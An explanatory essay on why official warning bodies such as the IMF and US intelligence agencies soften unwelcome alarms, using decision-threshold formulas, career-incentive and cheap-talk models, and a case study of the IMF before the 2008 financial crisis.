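# Why official early warning systems soften politically unwelcome alarms

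## What an official warning is and how to tell that one was softened

An official warning is a statement, by a body with a mandate to alert decision-makers, that a serious harm is likely enough to justify action. The International Monetary Fund warns of financial crises. The World Health Organization, the United Nations' health agency, can declare an international emergency when a disease spreads. US intelligence agencies jointly write National Intelligence Estimates, which are agreed judgements on matters such as whether a country is heading for war. More recently, some governments have set up bodies that test artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities. These warnings are meant to get others to act in time, and a monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college, defines warning as communication meant to prompt and enable a response.

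Softening means issuing a warning that is weaker, later, vaguer or less widely circulated than the issuer's own evidence supports, because the message is unwelcome. Identifying it requires showing both a gap between the evidence and the warning and the reason for that gap. An agency that never had the evidence did not soften its warning, and neither did one that kept quiet to protect a spy. The reason is usually harder to establish than the gap, since officials rarely write down that they toned down a warning to please a minister.

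### From the first sign to a decision

A warning passes through roughly six stages. Somebody notices a sign, such as troop movements or a jump in bank lending (detection). Analysts work out what it means and how likely the harm is (assessment). An author writes up the judgement (drafting), and superiors, sister agencies or sometimes the governments concerned approve the text (clearance). The text then has to reach people with the power to act (delivery), who may or may not act (action).

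Many people handle a warning before it reaches a decision-maker. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) describes how a US estimate is produced. Officers of the National Intelligence Council agree terms of reference with the agencies, and an analyst writes a draft. The Council reviews the draft, each agency reviews it separately, and the agencies' representatives then meet to go through it line by line. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes the units between analyst and decision-maker as potential veto points, which can stop or weaken a warning.

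A warning can also get lost without anyone meaning to suppress it. In 2014 Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group, and in 2015 it told the US National Security Agency what the group was doing to the Democratic National Committee. The agency told the FBI that summer. An FBI agent called the Committee in September, and the switchboard put the call through to a general help desk. The Committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. Ikani rates the analysis in this case a full success and the communication a significant failure. An investigator can therefore start from the point where a warning was lost or weakened, but needs separate evidence of motive.

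Strictly, softening can begin only once somebody has assessed the danger, because until then there is no judgement to weaken. Self-censorship, which means withholding or weakening a judgement for fear of a bad reaction without being told to, makes the starting point less clear, because an analyst may weaken the assessment while still forming it, before writing anything down.

### Five forms of softening

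Suppose engineers at a national dam inspectorate estimate a one in ten chance that a dam will fail in the spring floods. The minister opened the dam last year and is proud of it.

The inspectorate could leave the dam out of its annual report and describe only the other eleven (*omission*). It could include the dam but write that the spillway "would benefit from continued attention", which an engineer might recognize as a warning but a mayor would not (*vague wording*). It could print the one-in-ten figure in an annex, under a summary headed "Nation's dams in good condition" (*burial*). It could publish everything frankly, but in June, when the floods are over (*delay*). Or it could send the engineers' memo unaltered to the minister's private office, so that nobody in the valley below reads it (*restricted circulation*). Burial and restricted circulation leave the true figure in writing, so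 the inspectorate can later prove that it warned.

It can be hard to tell whether a real warning was softened. In April 2013 IMF staff saw that easy money in rich countries could leave emerging economies exposed to a sudden halt in foreign capital. *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, an evaluation paper (Zettelmeyer 2018), found that a briefing note for the G20 governments stated this risk concisely, while the much longer *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly survey of financial dangers, put it in a box inside a thematic chapter. Zettelmeyer's explanation for the less prominent placement is that the report's staff thought the end of easy money was still far off, although the placement alone might suggest that they played down the warning.

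### The warning threshold

The warning threshold is the probability of a harm above which an official body should issue a warning. It depends on the damage that would be done by a false alarm (a warning of something that does not happen) and by a missed alarm (no warning of something that does).

Let p be the probability of the harm, F the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed alarm. Measure both costs against having made the right call, so that a correct warning and a correct silence each cost nothing. A body that warns pays F whenever the harm fails to arrive, which comes to (1 − p)F on average. A body that stays silent pays pL on average. Warning is the cheaper choice when

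pL > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + L).

If F is 5 and L is 100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The dam engineers' probability of one in ten is well above it. At that probability, the average loss would be 10 without a warning and 4.5 with one.

Weather forecasters use this rule routinely. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives the example of a town whose residents consider a missed flood above 3 metres about as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for a warning at 50%. They consider a miss three times worse than a false alarm for water above 4 metres and four times worse above 6 metres, which lowers the threshold to 25% and 20%. In computer security, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%.

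In an older version of the formula, a user can pay C to prepare and so avoid a loss of L, and should prepare whenever p exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, traces this version to work from 1952 and 1977. With C = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is 5%, compared with 4.8% from the other formula. They differ because in the older model the user pays C even when the storm comes, so the net cost of missing it is L − C. Substituting that for L in F/(F + L), with F = C, gives exactly C/L.

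A body with a low threshold for warning will usually look wrong, even when it is right to warn, because a harm with a 5% probability fails to occur nineteen times in twenty. One principle in the National Intelligence University monograph is to focus on possibilities over probabilities, which might therefore be sensible when the harm is large.

The formula also assumes that somebody will heed the warning and that the response will work. Suppose the chance of that is only h, while a false alarm costs F regardless, say through panic in the markets. The expected gain from warning then falls to phL, and the threshold rises to F/(F + hL). If h is one in five, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%. (If a false alarm costs something only when people act on it, as with an evacuation, h reduces the expected gain and the expected cost by the same proportion, so the threshold doesn't change.) An official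 who expects to be ignored may therefore have a legitimate reason to stay silent, even if silence is also convenient.

The formula's other assumptions are also doubtful. It leaves out the possibility that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings. It treats p as fixed, but a warning can change p, as when a public alarm about a bank starts a run on it. F and L measure losses to society, which may be quite different from the harm to an official's own career.

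The formula also does not give the values of F and L. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) study statistical models that give early warning of crises. They object to the usual practice of choosing the threshold afterwards, based on what would have worked best on past data, because such thresholds shift as new data come in and perform worse on new cases. One of their alternatives is to set the threshold beforehand from the policymaker's preferences alone. If a warning body did this publicly, outsiders could check for softening more easily by comparing its staff's probabilities with the threshold it had already accepted.

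### Failures that resemble softening

Some bodies fail to warn of a danger because they don't see it. Commodity prices collapsed from 2014, with recessions in Brazil, Russia, Nigeria and elsewhere, but the IMF's financial stability reports analysed the danger only after it had arrived. Zettelmeyer calls the omission inexcusable, given how often falling commodity prices have caused crises in emerging economies. Background sections of the IMF's main economic report had discussed falling prices in 2013, but the point never reached the list of key risks, perhaps because one part of the research department was not talking to another. In Britain, planners before 2020 prepared for influenza. According to Ikani, the government's 2018 risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the highest impact rating, five out of five, and gave new infectious diseases three. This is closer to groupthink, a cohesive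 group's failure to question its shared premises, than to softening, because the planners seem to have believed what they wrote.

Honest uncertainty is another case, in which staff have considered the danger but underestimated it. In a hypothetical example from Zettelmeyer, staff warn of any event they think has more than a 2% chance of happening. They put one event at 1% when the true figure is 20%, so they give no warning. After it happens, they put the chance of a repeat at 5% and issue a warning. This makes them look foolish, though they reported their beliefs faithfully both times. Experts can also underestimate a danger. Ikani notes that in a poll of 905 international relations scholars on the eve of Russia's move into Crimea in 2014, only 14% thought annexation likely.

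Uncertainty can still serve as a pretext for withholding a warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, blames repeated military surprises on the quest for completely unambiguous warning. If analysts cannot say whether a risk is 6% or 20%, and the threshold for warning is 4.8%, their doubt is no reason to keep quiet, because both estimates are above the threshold.

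Leaders can also ignore a clear warning, as they did with one that US intelligence agencies produced in October 1990. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990) opens with the judgement that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and probably dissolve within two. It predicts that economic reform would not prevent this and that the violence would be "intractable and bitter". No agency added a dissenting footnote. Treverton and Miles, who interviewed many of the officials involved, found no apparent effect on policy.

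The estimate's first draft was milder. It concluded that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through" because the army's officers would find collapse too grim a prospect to allow. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who had commissioned the estimate, visited Belgrade during the drafting, came back unconvinced, and assigned a different drafter.

The final version was clear but partly wrong. The agencies predicted a long Albanian uprising in Kosovo and thought a full-scale war between the republics unlikely because the uprising would tie down Serbia's forces. It did not break out, which left those forces free to fight elsewhere.

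Nobody acted on the estimate, partly because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August and the breakup of the Soviet Union left senior officials little attention to spare. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, had both served in Belgrade, and Treverton and Miles suspect that this made the estimate harder to accept. European governments also asked Washington to wait. David Gompert, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that the estimate confirmed what he already knew and offered no course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible". James Dobbins of the State Department thought the long notice had itself done damage, because officials could always put off dealing with a crisis that was a year away.

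Van Heuven thought the agencies would probably not have agreed unanimously on the estimate if it had included policy options, so they did leave out something that might have divided them. But the options were not evidence of danger, and the estimate stated the danger in its first line.

### Comparing documents

Officials rarely record their motives, so investigators compare documents instead. The most direct comparison is between what a body judged in private and what it published. In July 2016 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, said publicly that the agencies were unsure who was behind the hacking of the Democrats, although by Ikani's account they had already correctly attributed it to Russia. Ikani explains this gap by the agencies' wish to keep their evidence secret. Investigators have to rule out secrecy as the explanation before they can say a warning was softened.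 They also have to check the dates, since a private note from March and a public report from September may rest on different facts.

If a judgement grows milder from one draft to the next while the evidence stays the same, and the change follows comments from somebody who disliked the message, softening is the likely explanation. The Yugoslavia estimate grew stronger between drafts, after a trip to Belgrade. Comparing drafts has a serious limitation, because it can't detect softening by an analyst who censors the very first version.

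An investigator can also compare how a body treats weak and powerful subjects with similar risks. If two countries have equally shaky banks and the monitor writes sharply only about the small one, the evidence cannot explain the difference. Critics have made this charge against the IMF. But similar risks are hard to identify. Between April 2014 and April 2015, the IMF warned with rising urgency in its financial stability reports about US company loans that gave lenders little protection, while the IMF team that reviews the US economy each year gave the subject less weight and then dropped it. A suspicious reader would see deference to the IMF's largest shareholder. Zettelmeyer reports that the US team thought its colleagues were overstating the risk. That may well be right, but people can also come to believe something sincerely after years of listening to those they monitor, so suspicion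 should rest on more than one kind of comparison.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. Official inquiries are very prone to it, because they open the files after the disaster and find the one memo that predicted it among hundreds that predicted other things. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* summarises the work of Professor Meyer, who asks whether scholars have exaggerated the quality of the warnings that leaders received and underrated the difficulty of knowing whom to believe. The resulting book, *Warning about War*, has a chapter on the misidentification of warnings. This objection applies less to the Yugoslavia estimate than to most warnings, since its text is public and anyone can check how plain it was. In general, the fair test is whether the warning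 matched what its issuer believed on the day.

Studying only disasters can also mislead. Suppose an agency issues 200 assessments and softens 40 of them. Disaster follows 2 of the softened assessments and 8 of the 160 candid ones, which is 5% of each group. A historian who reads only the ten disaster files finds softening in two of them and may conclude that it caused a fifth of the disasters, although disaster was equally common in both groups. The historian also misses the other 38 softened assessments, which were failures of candour even though no disaster followed.

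Ikani finds that research on warning concentrates on single cases of failure, partly because successes often stay classified. Ikani adds that many successful warnings look like false alarms, because someone acted and the harm never came. Counting misses and false alarms doesn't solve this problem. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) shows that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster (one for whom events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time) need not produce the two in any particular ratio, so the ratio is weak evidence of performance.

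Financial warnings usually name a weakness and a shock that would expose it. Zettelmeyer suggests that waiting for the shock and seeing whether the predicted damage follows is a better test of whether a body exaggerates than counting. In 2015 and 2016, capital flows into emerging economies fell about as badly as in 2008–09, which by the IMF's analysis should have caused havoc among heavily indebted companies. Several countries went into recession, but no comparable wave of debt crises followed. Zettelmeyer still judged the warnings reasonable given the information available at the time, and left open whether the weakness had been smaller than the staff believed or whether governments had reduced it, possibly by following the IMF's advice.

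## Why a careful official may understate a risk

Officials who sign a warning risk their own careers. Suppose an official puts the chance of a banking crisis at 20%, above the public's threshold of 4.8%. A false alarm that nobody else raised would do the official 10 units of harm, in ridicule and lost promotions. A miss would do only 2, because every other forecaster missed the crisis too. By the threshold formula, the official's private threshold is 10/12, or 83%. At a 20% chance of crisis, the official's expected harm is 8 from warning and 0.4 from keeping quiet. For the public, a false alarm does 5 units of harm and a miss does 100, so its expected harm is 4 if the official warns and 20 if the official keeps quiet.

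An official can reach this decision after careful work and without hearing from any minister. Tougher penalties may not change it, because the threshold for warning depends only on the ratio between blame for a miss and blame for a false alarm. Doubling both leaves the threshold at 83%. If blame for misses alone rises from 2 to 10, the threshold falls to 50%. At 40 it is 20%, and the official is indifferent between warning and not warning. At 200 it matches the public's 4.8%. An employer who wants officials to warn exactly when the public would want them to must therefore make the penalty for a miss twenty times the penalty for a false alarm.

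### Being wrong alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses reputation to explain why a shared mistake would harm a person less than a lone one. In its model, two company managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the second sees what the first did. Smart managers receive useful information and dumb ones receive noise, but neither manager knows which type they are. Employers then judge both managers by their decisions and the outcome. The model also assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, since the same misleading evidence can fool them all, so disagreement suggests that at least one manager is dumb.

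For example, suppose two analysts, Anna and then Ben, report on whether a country's banks are heading for a crisis. Beforehand, a crisis and calm are equally likely. Half of all analysts are smart. The smart ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest in effect toss a coin. Anna reports that the banks are safe, but Ben's evidence points to a crisis.

If Ben agrees with Anna and a crisis follows, an employer who takes both reports at face value will put the chance that he is smart at 46%. If he warns and no crisis comes, that chance is 13%. Being right alone would earn him 53%, against 65% for being right along with Anna. Since his evidence and hers cancel out, Ben should think a crisis as likely as not, so on average agreeing gives him 56% and warning gives him 33%. He agrees, and nobody learns what he saw. (Employers may realize that Ben would have agreed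 anyway, in which case his report tells them nothing and he stays at 50%. That is still better than 33%.)

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this result does not require shared mistakes. Even if smart people err independently, whoever decides later will generally copy the earlier decision when it agrees with prior expectations.

Their analysis also implies that when a danger is rare, even the first person to report may keep quiet. Suppose crises occur in 5% of years and an official's evidence is right 80% of the time. Evidence of a crisis then raises its probability only to about 17%. An official who cares only about looking accurate will stay silent, because silence will prove correct about five times in six. Yet 17% is more than three times the public's threshold.

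### Agreeing with the boss

Most officials also have to satisfy a superior long before any crisis arrives. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied what happens when superiors judge work by comparing it with their own opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simple example. A boss wants an estimate of some quantity, and an employee can make a better estimate by working harder. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward hard work only by checking how close the employee's figure is to the boss's own. An employee with some idea of the boss's figure then gains by moving towards it.

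In Prendergast's model, the pressure to conform comes from the attempt to reward effort, so a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its staff honest. Warnings fit the model well because a forecast of a 20% chance of crisis is compatible with either outcome, so it could take many such forecasts to reveal whether an analyst's figures were any good.

*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) argues that a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. But an official whose promotion depends on a superior's general impression does not have such a contract.

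Even where contracts are possible, rewarding bad news is difficult. *Is No News Bad News?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employee who works on a project and privately learns how likely it is to succeed. The best contract pays an employee who warns of failure less than one whose project succeeds, but more than one whose project fails without warning. If the boss responds to a warning by cancelling the project, however, nobody sees how it would have turned out, and some of the evidence of how hard the employee worked is lost. Levitt and Snyder find that the boss may do best to promise in advance not to cancel some projects that are expected to lose money. A public body that wants to reward good warnings faces a similar difficulty, because a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm.

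A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide any opinion until the last moment, but real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their views plain. The blog Overcoming Bias points to this as an oddity in Prendergast's model. One reason it suggests is that a boss's own superiors judge the boss partly by whether subordinates agree with him or her.

Suppose five officials must approve a warning in turn, and each cuts the stated probability by a quarter, which any of them could defend as ordinary caution. The analyst's 20% becomes 15%, then 11%, 8%, 6% and 4.7%, just below the public's 5% threshold for a warning. If the officials can only approve or block the text, the most reluctant one decides whether it is issued. One official who privately requires a probability of 83% can block a warning that the other four would have issued at 5%.

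### True warnings that look biased

An adviser may also hold back for the listener's sake. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but whom the decision-maker suspects of bias. The adviser sees imperfect evidence and sends a message, the decision-maker acts, and the truth comes out. They then face a new decision, for which the adviser will again have useful information.

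Suppose a health minister thinks there is a 50% chance that an epidemiologist is an alarmist, who always reports a dangerous outbreak in the hope of a stronger response. Otherwise, the epidemiologist is honest and reports what the evidence indicates, which is right 75% of the time. Half of outbreaks are dangerous. By Morris's formulas, if a warning turns out to be wrong, the minister's estimate of the chance that the epidemiologist is honest falls to 20%. Even if the warning turns out to be right, the estimate falls to 43%, because alarmists warn more often than honest epidemiologists. A reassuring report raises it to 100%, even if the outbreak turns out to be dangerous.

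An honest epidemiologist who wants the minister to listen next time has a reason to suppress a true warning now. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser's message will carry no information. This also hurts the minister, who has to decide without the adviser's evidence.

In the model, an adviser holds back only when the present decision matters less than later ones, so there is less reason to expect silence about a catastrophe than about a moderate danger. Morris also notes that advisers may stay honest if they can prove afterwards what evidence they had. This would help an epidemiologist with laboratory results more than one relying on experience and judgement.

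Loury had made a similar argument informally in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994). People who care about their standing in a group avoid statements that offend its values, so listeners come to suspect anyone who still makes them. Loury expected speakers to resort to euphemisms and platitudes, as the dam inspectorate did with its vague wording about the spillway.

### When officials warn too much

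The same incentives can produce too many warnings. If one engineer alone will take the blame for a dam failure, missing it might harm that engineer 100 times as much as a false alarm would. The engineer will then warn whenever the chance of failure is above about 1%, even if the public would rather not be warned of a 2% danger. So a body might warn too often about a danger for which it alone is responsible, even if it warns too rarely about one that every forecaster is watching.

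Suspicion of bias can also lead an honest official to understate a risk. In Morris's model, honest advisers avoid whatever message a biased adviser would send. If the minister suspected the epidemiologist of protecting the tourist trade, an honest epidemiologist would instead have a reason to raise the alarm too often. If the minister suspected bias in both directions, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle, provided advisers can choose among several grades of alarm.

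Some people may also contradict authority to look clever. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that subordinates can signal ability by defying an instruction when only they know how good their information is. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, study why experts with careers to advance sometimes choose the unwelcome message. So to tell which way career concerns will distort a warning, an investigator also has to know whom the official wants to impress and which mistake that person would punish.

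### What an informed listener can correct

Ministers know that officials have careers to protect, and might allow for this when reading their reports. If an official always halves the true figure, a minister who knows this can double the reported one. Morris mentions a harmless kind of political correctness in which speakers change only their words and listeners still work out what they mean.

However, the official may respond to the correction. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different actions. A survey of the same name by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) sets out a simple version. Adapted to warnings, it has a danger between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The minister wants a response equal to the danger, and the official wants one 1/8 lower. Each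 loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they prefer.

If the minister believed exact figures, the official would subtract 1/8 and report a danger of 0.6 as 0.475. The minister would learn to add the 1/8 back, the official would subtract more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. A cruder report can remain credible if it states only whether the danger is above or below 0.75. The minister responds to "below" with 0.375, the average danger in that range, and to "above" with 0.875. An official who sees a danger of exactly 0.75 wants a response of 0.625, halfway between the two, and so is indifferent between the messages. The official prefers the weaker response when the danger is lower than 0.75 and the stronger one when it is higher, and so has no reason to misreport.

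Neither side can then gain by behaving differently, but the official sends the same message for a danger of 0.7 as for a danger of 0.1. Crawford and Sobel proved that under fairly general conditions every stable pattern of communication takes this form: the possible values are divided into ranges, and the sender reveals only which range the value is in. Kono and Kandori corrected mistakes in part of the proof in a 2021 *Corrigendum*, and the theorem stands. In the simple version, the official can reveal narrower ranges when the two sides' aims are closer. Once their preferred responses differ by 1/4 or more, the official's messages cannot convey any information about the danger.

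The minister in this model is right on average, since each response equals the average danger in the range, but may still respond badly to a particular danger. Suppose an agency assesses 100 dangers, 80 with a probability of 1%, 15 with 20% and 5 with 90%. Its officials warn only above 83%, and the minister knows both facts. The minister can calculate that the unreported dangers have an average probability of 4%. Since this is below the public's threshold of 4.8%, the minister should do nothing about any of the 95, though the 15 with a probability of 20% deserved a response. Knowing about the bias doesn't help, because the minister can't tell which of the 95 those are.

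To correct a softened estimate, a reader also needs to know how much it was softened. In the chain of five officials who each trim the estimate by a quarter, a reader who knows about all five cuts can work back from 4.7% to 20%, but one who thinks only two officials trimmed it will get about 8%.

A public warning has several audiences, who may interpret it differently. Blume and colleagues describe work by Farrell and Gibbons on a sender with two receivers. Speaking publicly can make it possible for the sender to be honest when they would have misled each receiver in private, because they want to mislead the two in opposite directions. It can also prevent the sender from being honest when they could have told one receiver the truth in private. A bank supervisor might tell the finance minister frankly about a weak bank but be unable to say the same in public, because depositors would start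 a run.

### Tests

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), Cai and Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students in Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message about it, and the receiver chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a higher one. The experimenters varied how much higher, and paired no two students more than once.

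| Gap between the two players' ideal choices | Rounds observed | Correlation of true number and choice, in theory | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.707 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

As the theory predicts, receivers' choices reflected less of the senders' information as the players' interests diverged. The theory also predicts that with a gap of 4, senders will reveal nothing and receivers will ignore them. But senders were more honest than self-interest required, and receivers used their messages. The correlation was 0.391 between the true number and the message, and 0.542 between the message and the choice.

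Receivers, however, trusted the messages too much. When the message was 5, the true number averaged 3.25. Although the messages contained useful information, receivers earned an average of 65.84 points a round, less than the 71.59 they could have averaged by ignoring every message and always choosing 5.

Chung and Harbaugh found similar behaviour in an experiment on expert recommendations. Experts pandered to the decision-makers, who only partly discounted the advice. Most experts were somewhat reluctant to lie. Telling decision-makers about the experts' incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

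These experiments support the claims about diverging interests and incomplete correction more than the claims about careers, because a student who sends a misleading number to a stranger has no reputation to protect or superior to please. Cai and Wang note that field tests are hard because outsiders can rarely observe the messages or how far the two sides' interests differ.

Some evidence comes from workplaces. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite findings that security analysts' forecasting errors are correlated, as they would be if analysts copied one another to protect their reputations. Analysts who honestly relied on the same company accounts would also make correlated errors, so this is weak evidence of such copying. CBIA's *Are 'Yes Men' Killing Your Company's Projects?* (2014), a business association's summary of research based on 14 earlier investigations, reports that employees at all levels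 misstate how projects are going, and lists career ambitions among several motives. This is closer to the behaviour of a nervous official, but a company usually finds out whether its project worked, whereas a warning body may wait decades for a crisis that would test its judgement.

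## The IMF before the 2008 crisis

Governments own the International Monetary Fund, which had 187 members in 2010. An Executive Board of 24 directors represents the members and oversees the managing director and staff. Each member's votes depend mainly on how much money it contributes, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States has the most votes, enough to block the biggest decisions on its own, so IMF economists who criticize US policy are criticizing the Fund's largest shareholder.

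The IMF warns its members through surveillance, its regular monitoring of the world economy and of each country's policies. Twice a year the staff publish two global reports, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, and they also brief the Board in confidence on the main risks. Each country has an Article IV consultation, usually once a year, in which a team visits, questions officials and writes a report for the Board. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank also began examining countries' banks and markets more closely, though governments could refuse.

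The crisis that tested this system began in the US housing market. House prices peaked in 2006, and borrowers with weak credit histories began to default on their "subprime" mortgages. By mid-2007 banks were having trouble borrowing from one another. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the crisis spread around the world.

### The evaluation

The Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's work independently of its management, studied the failure in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011). The study concentrated on 2004 to 2007 and covered 40 economies. The evaluators read public and internal documents and interviewed staff, managers, Board members and national officials. They discarded unusual claims made by only one person unless other evidence supported them. Background papers under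 the same title gave more detail, including Banerji (2010) on the global reports and Wagner (2010) on the country reviews.

The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile and had told its members about them, not whether it had predicted the crisis. They openly used hindsight, to draw lessons rather than assign blame. They chose many of the countries because the crisis had hit them, so the study cannot show how often similar optimism turned out to be justified. Its comparisons between countries, and between private and public statements, are therefore better evidence of softening than the fact that optimistic reports preceded the crisis.

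### The main message

In the April 2007 *Outlook*, IMF staff forecast that world growth would remain strong and judged that the risks had declined since the previous September. As late as August, managers called the outlook "very favorable". They most stressed the danger that foreigners might suddenly stop financing the US trade deficit, causing the dollar to plunge, but investors instead bought dollars for safety when the crisis came.

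The *Global Financial Stability Report* covered more of the relevant dangers. In 2005 it warned that investors had become complacent and that complex financial products might be impossible to sell in a panic. But Lamdany and colleagues found that it described these risks in general terms, under reassuring headlines and without estimating the possible losses. In April 2006 both global reports discussed the growing share of unconventional US mortgages, but the staff expected a housing slowdown to do little harm to the financial sector because defaults had been rare and lenders had passed many of the loans on to investors.

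Few of these details reached the *Outlook*'s main message. National officials told the evaluators that they had noticed no warning of a crisis, and many admitted that they had time to read only the executive summaries. Most of the staff seem to have believed the reassuring summary rather than used it to hide a danger they recognized. If they had been hiding one, their private papers should have been gloomier than their public statements. But the confidential Board briefings largely matched those statements, and in July 2007 the staff were still telling the Board that the global expansion would stay strong. Wagner likewise found that, with a few exceptions, staff raised the same concerns with governments in private as in public.

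This test is incomplete because staff sometimes delivered the most sensitive messages orally. Some officials who received them admitted to the evaluators that they could not remember what staff had told them.

A minority inside the IMF objected. In spring 2005 one executive director described the staff's favourable assessment as "the calm before the storm". That autumn an IMF department warned that bubbles do the most damage when they last long enough for almost every institution to believe in a new paradigm. In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts described how falling house prices could hurt banks in several countries through their US mortgage investments, but nobody followed this up. The IMF therefore had some of the evidence, although most of its economists may have considered it and honestly found it unconvincing.

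### Stronger signs of softening in 2008

The private and public messages differed more once the crisis had started. In March 2008, just after the US investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, financial experts at the IMF wrote an analysis that the IMF did not publish. According to Banerji, they concluded that Lehman Brothers would suffer most from Bear Stearns's troubles and that a Lehman default would do far more damage to others. They also estimated that, under certain conditions, the entire system had a more than 20% chance of defaulting.

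In April 2008, IMF staff publicly warned that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some rich countries called this alarmist, and deputies on the IMF's ministerial committee said the same of the staff's analysis of a severe global slump. Governments also turned down an IMF proposal for joint talks on how to use public money to calm the markets.

In May, IMF managers said publicly that the worst news was over. They may have softened their message under pressure or sincerely changed their minds. US authorities had just stepped in to support the banks, and in July the staff told the Board in confidence that the risk of an extreme financial event had eased. Banerji found significant disagreement among staff that summer, so some were probably more worried than the public message suggested.

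### Praise for American and British finance

In their country reports, IMF staff not only failed to criticize the United States but praised its financial sector, which they called resilient and well regulated in 2005. They first analysed subprime lending in July 2007, more than six months after problems with it had surfaced, and still judged the main banks sound and a "soft landing" of the economy most likely. They thought securitization, the bundling of loans into investments that banks could sell, had spread the risk of default widely, but much of the risk remained with firms closely tied to the large banks.

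The IMF's reports on Britain were similar. In a 2006 review, the staff noted that British banks were relying more on borrowing from financial markets and that subprime lending was growing, but still ranked the banking system among the strongest in the advanced economies. In 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and the government nationalized it in February 2008.

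The staff also urged other countries to follow these examples. They told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more, and they observed that cautious Canadian banks earned lower returns than American ones. Lamdany and colleagues argue that some restrictions the staff wanted to remove in such countries later helped protect them from the crisis.

The IMF staff who gave this advice appear to have believed in the American model. Fear of offending the US Treasury doesn't easily explain the advice, because a cautious official could have avoided offence by saying little about American banks and had no need to recommend their methods to Canada. The staff were also willing to tell Germany and Canada, both influential members, that their banks fell short.

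### Iceland

Iceland's case also suggests sincere error. Between 2003 and the crisis, its banking sector grew from about 100% of the country's annual output to almost 1,000%. The banks had borrowed heavily abroad, and the government was much too small to rescue them.

In their 2007 report on Iceland, IMF staff mentioned the size of the country's banks but did not treat it as urgent. They worried more that the economy might overheat. They called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought its banks could withstand significant shocks. Earlier that year, an IMF task force had held up the staff's work on Iceland as an example of how to analyse financial risks.

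Investment banks were questioning whether Iceland's three largest private banks could survive, and one member of the IMF's Board compared the country to a hedge fund because it was borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. These doubts did not change the IMF's message. After the 2007 review, the IMF had no mission chief to lead its Iceland team for about six months.

In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on Iceland. One, on the financial sector, listed many weaknesses but suggested that the banks were managing them. It described new deposits from savers abroad as a strength and mentioned only in passing that these savers might withdraw their money quickly. The other, on the economy as a whole, warned that a prolonged shortage of foreign credit could cause severe financial strain. Iceland's three main banks collapsed in October.

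Iceland had very little power in the IMF, so the staff had no need to flatter it. They might have feared that a public warning would start a run on the banks, but that fear would explain silence better than praise. A simpler explanation is that they misjudged the banks, perhaps because they assumed serious crises did not happen in rich countries. The two reports contradicted each other, which also suggests that nobody had the job of reconciling them.

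### Unequal scrutiny

After the financial crises of the 1990s, the IMF paid particular attention to emerging markets (middle-income economies open to foreign investment). In 2001 it began regularly screening them in its Vulnerability Exercise. Using data up to September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF rescue programme as having medium or high vulnerability, which led staff to give these countries stronger warnings. A full test of the ratings would also count the countries that were rated this way and stayed out of trouble.

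The IMF did not screen advanced economies, although some senior staff and executive directors had suggested it as early as 2003–04. Lamdany and colleagues could not fully establish why. Some senior staff told them it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments that they were on the list.

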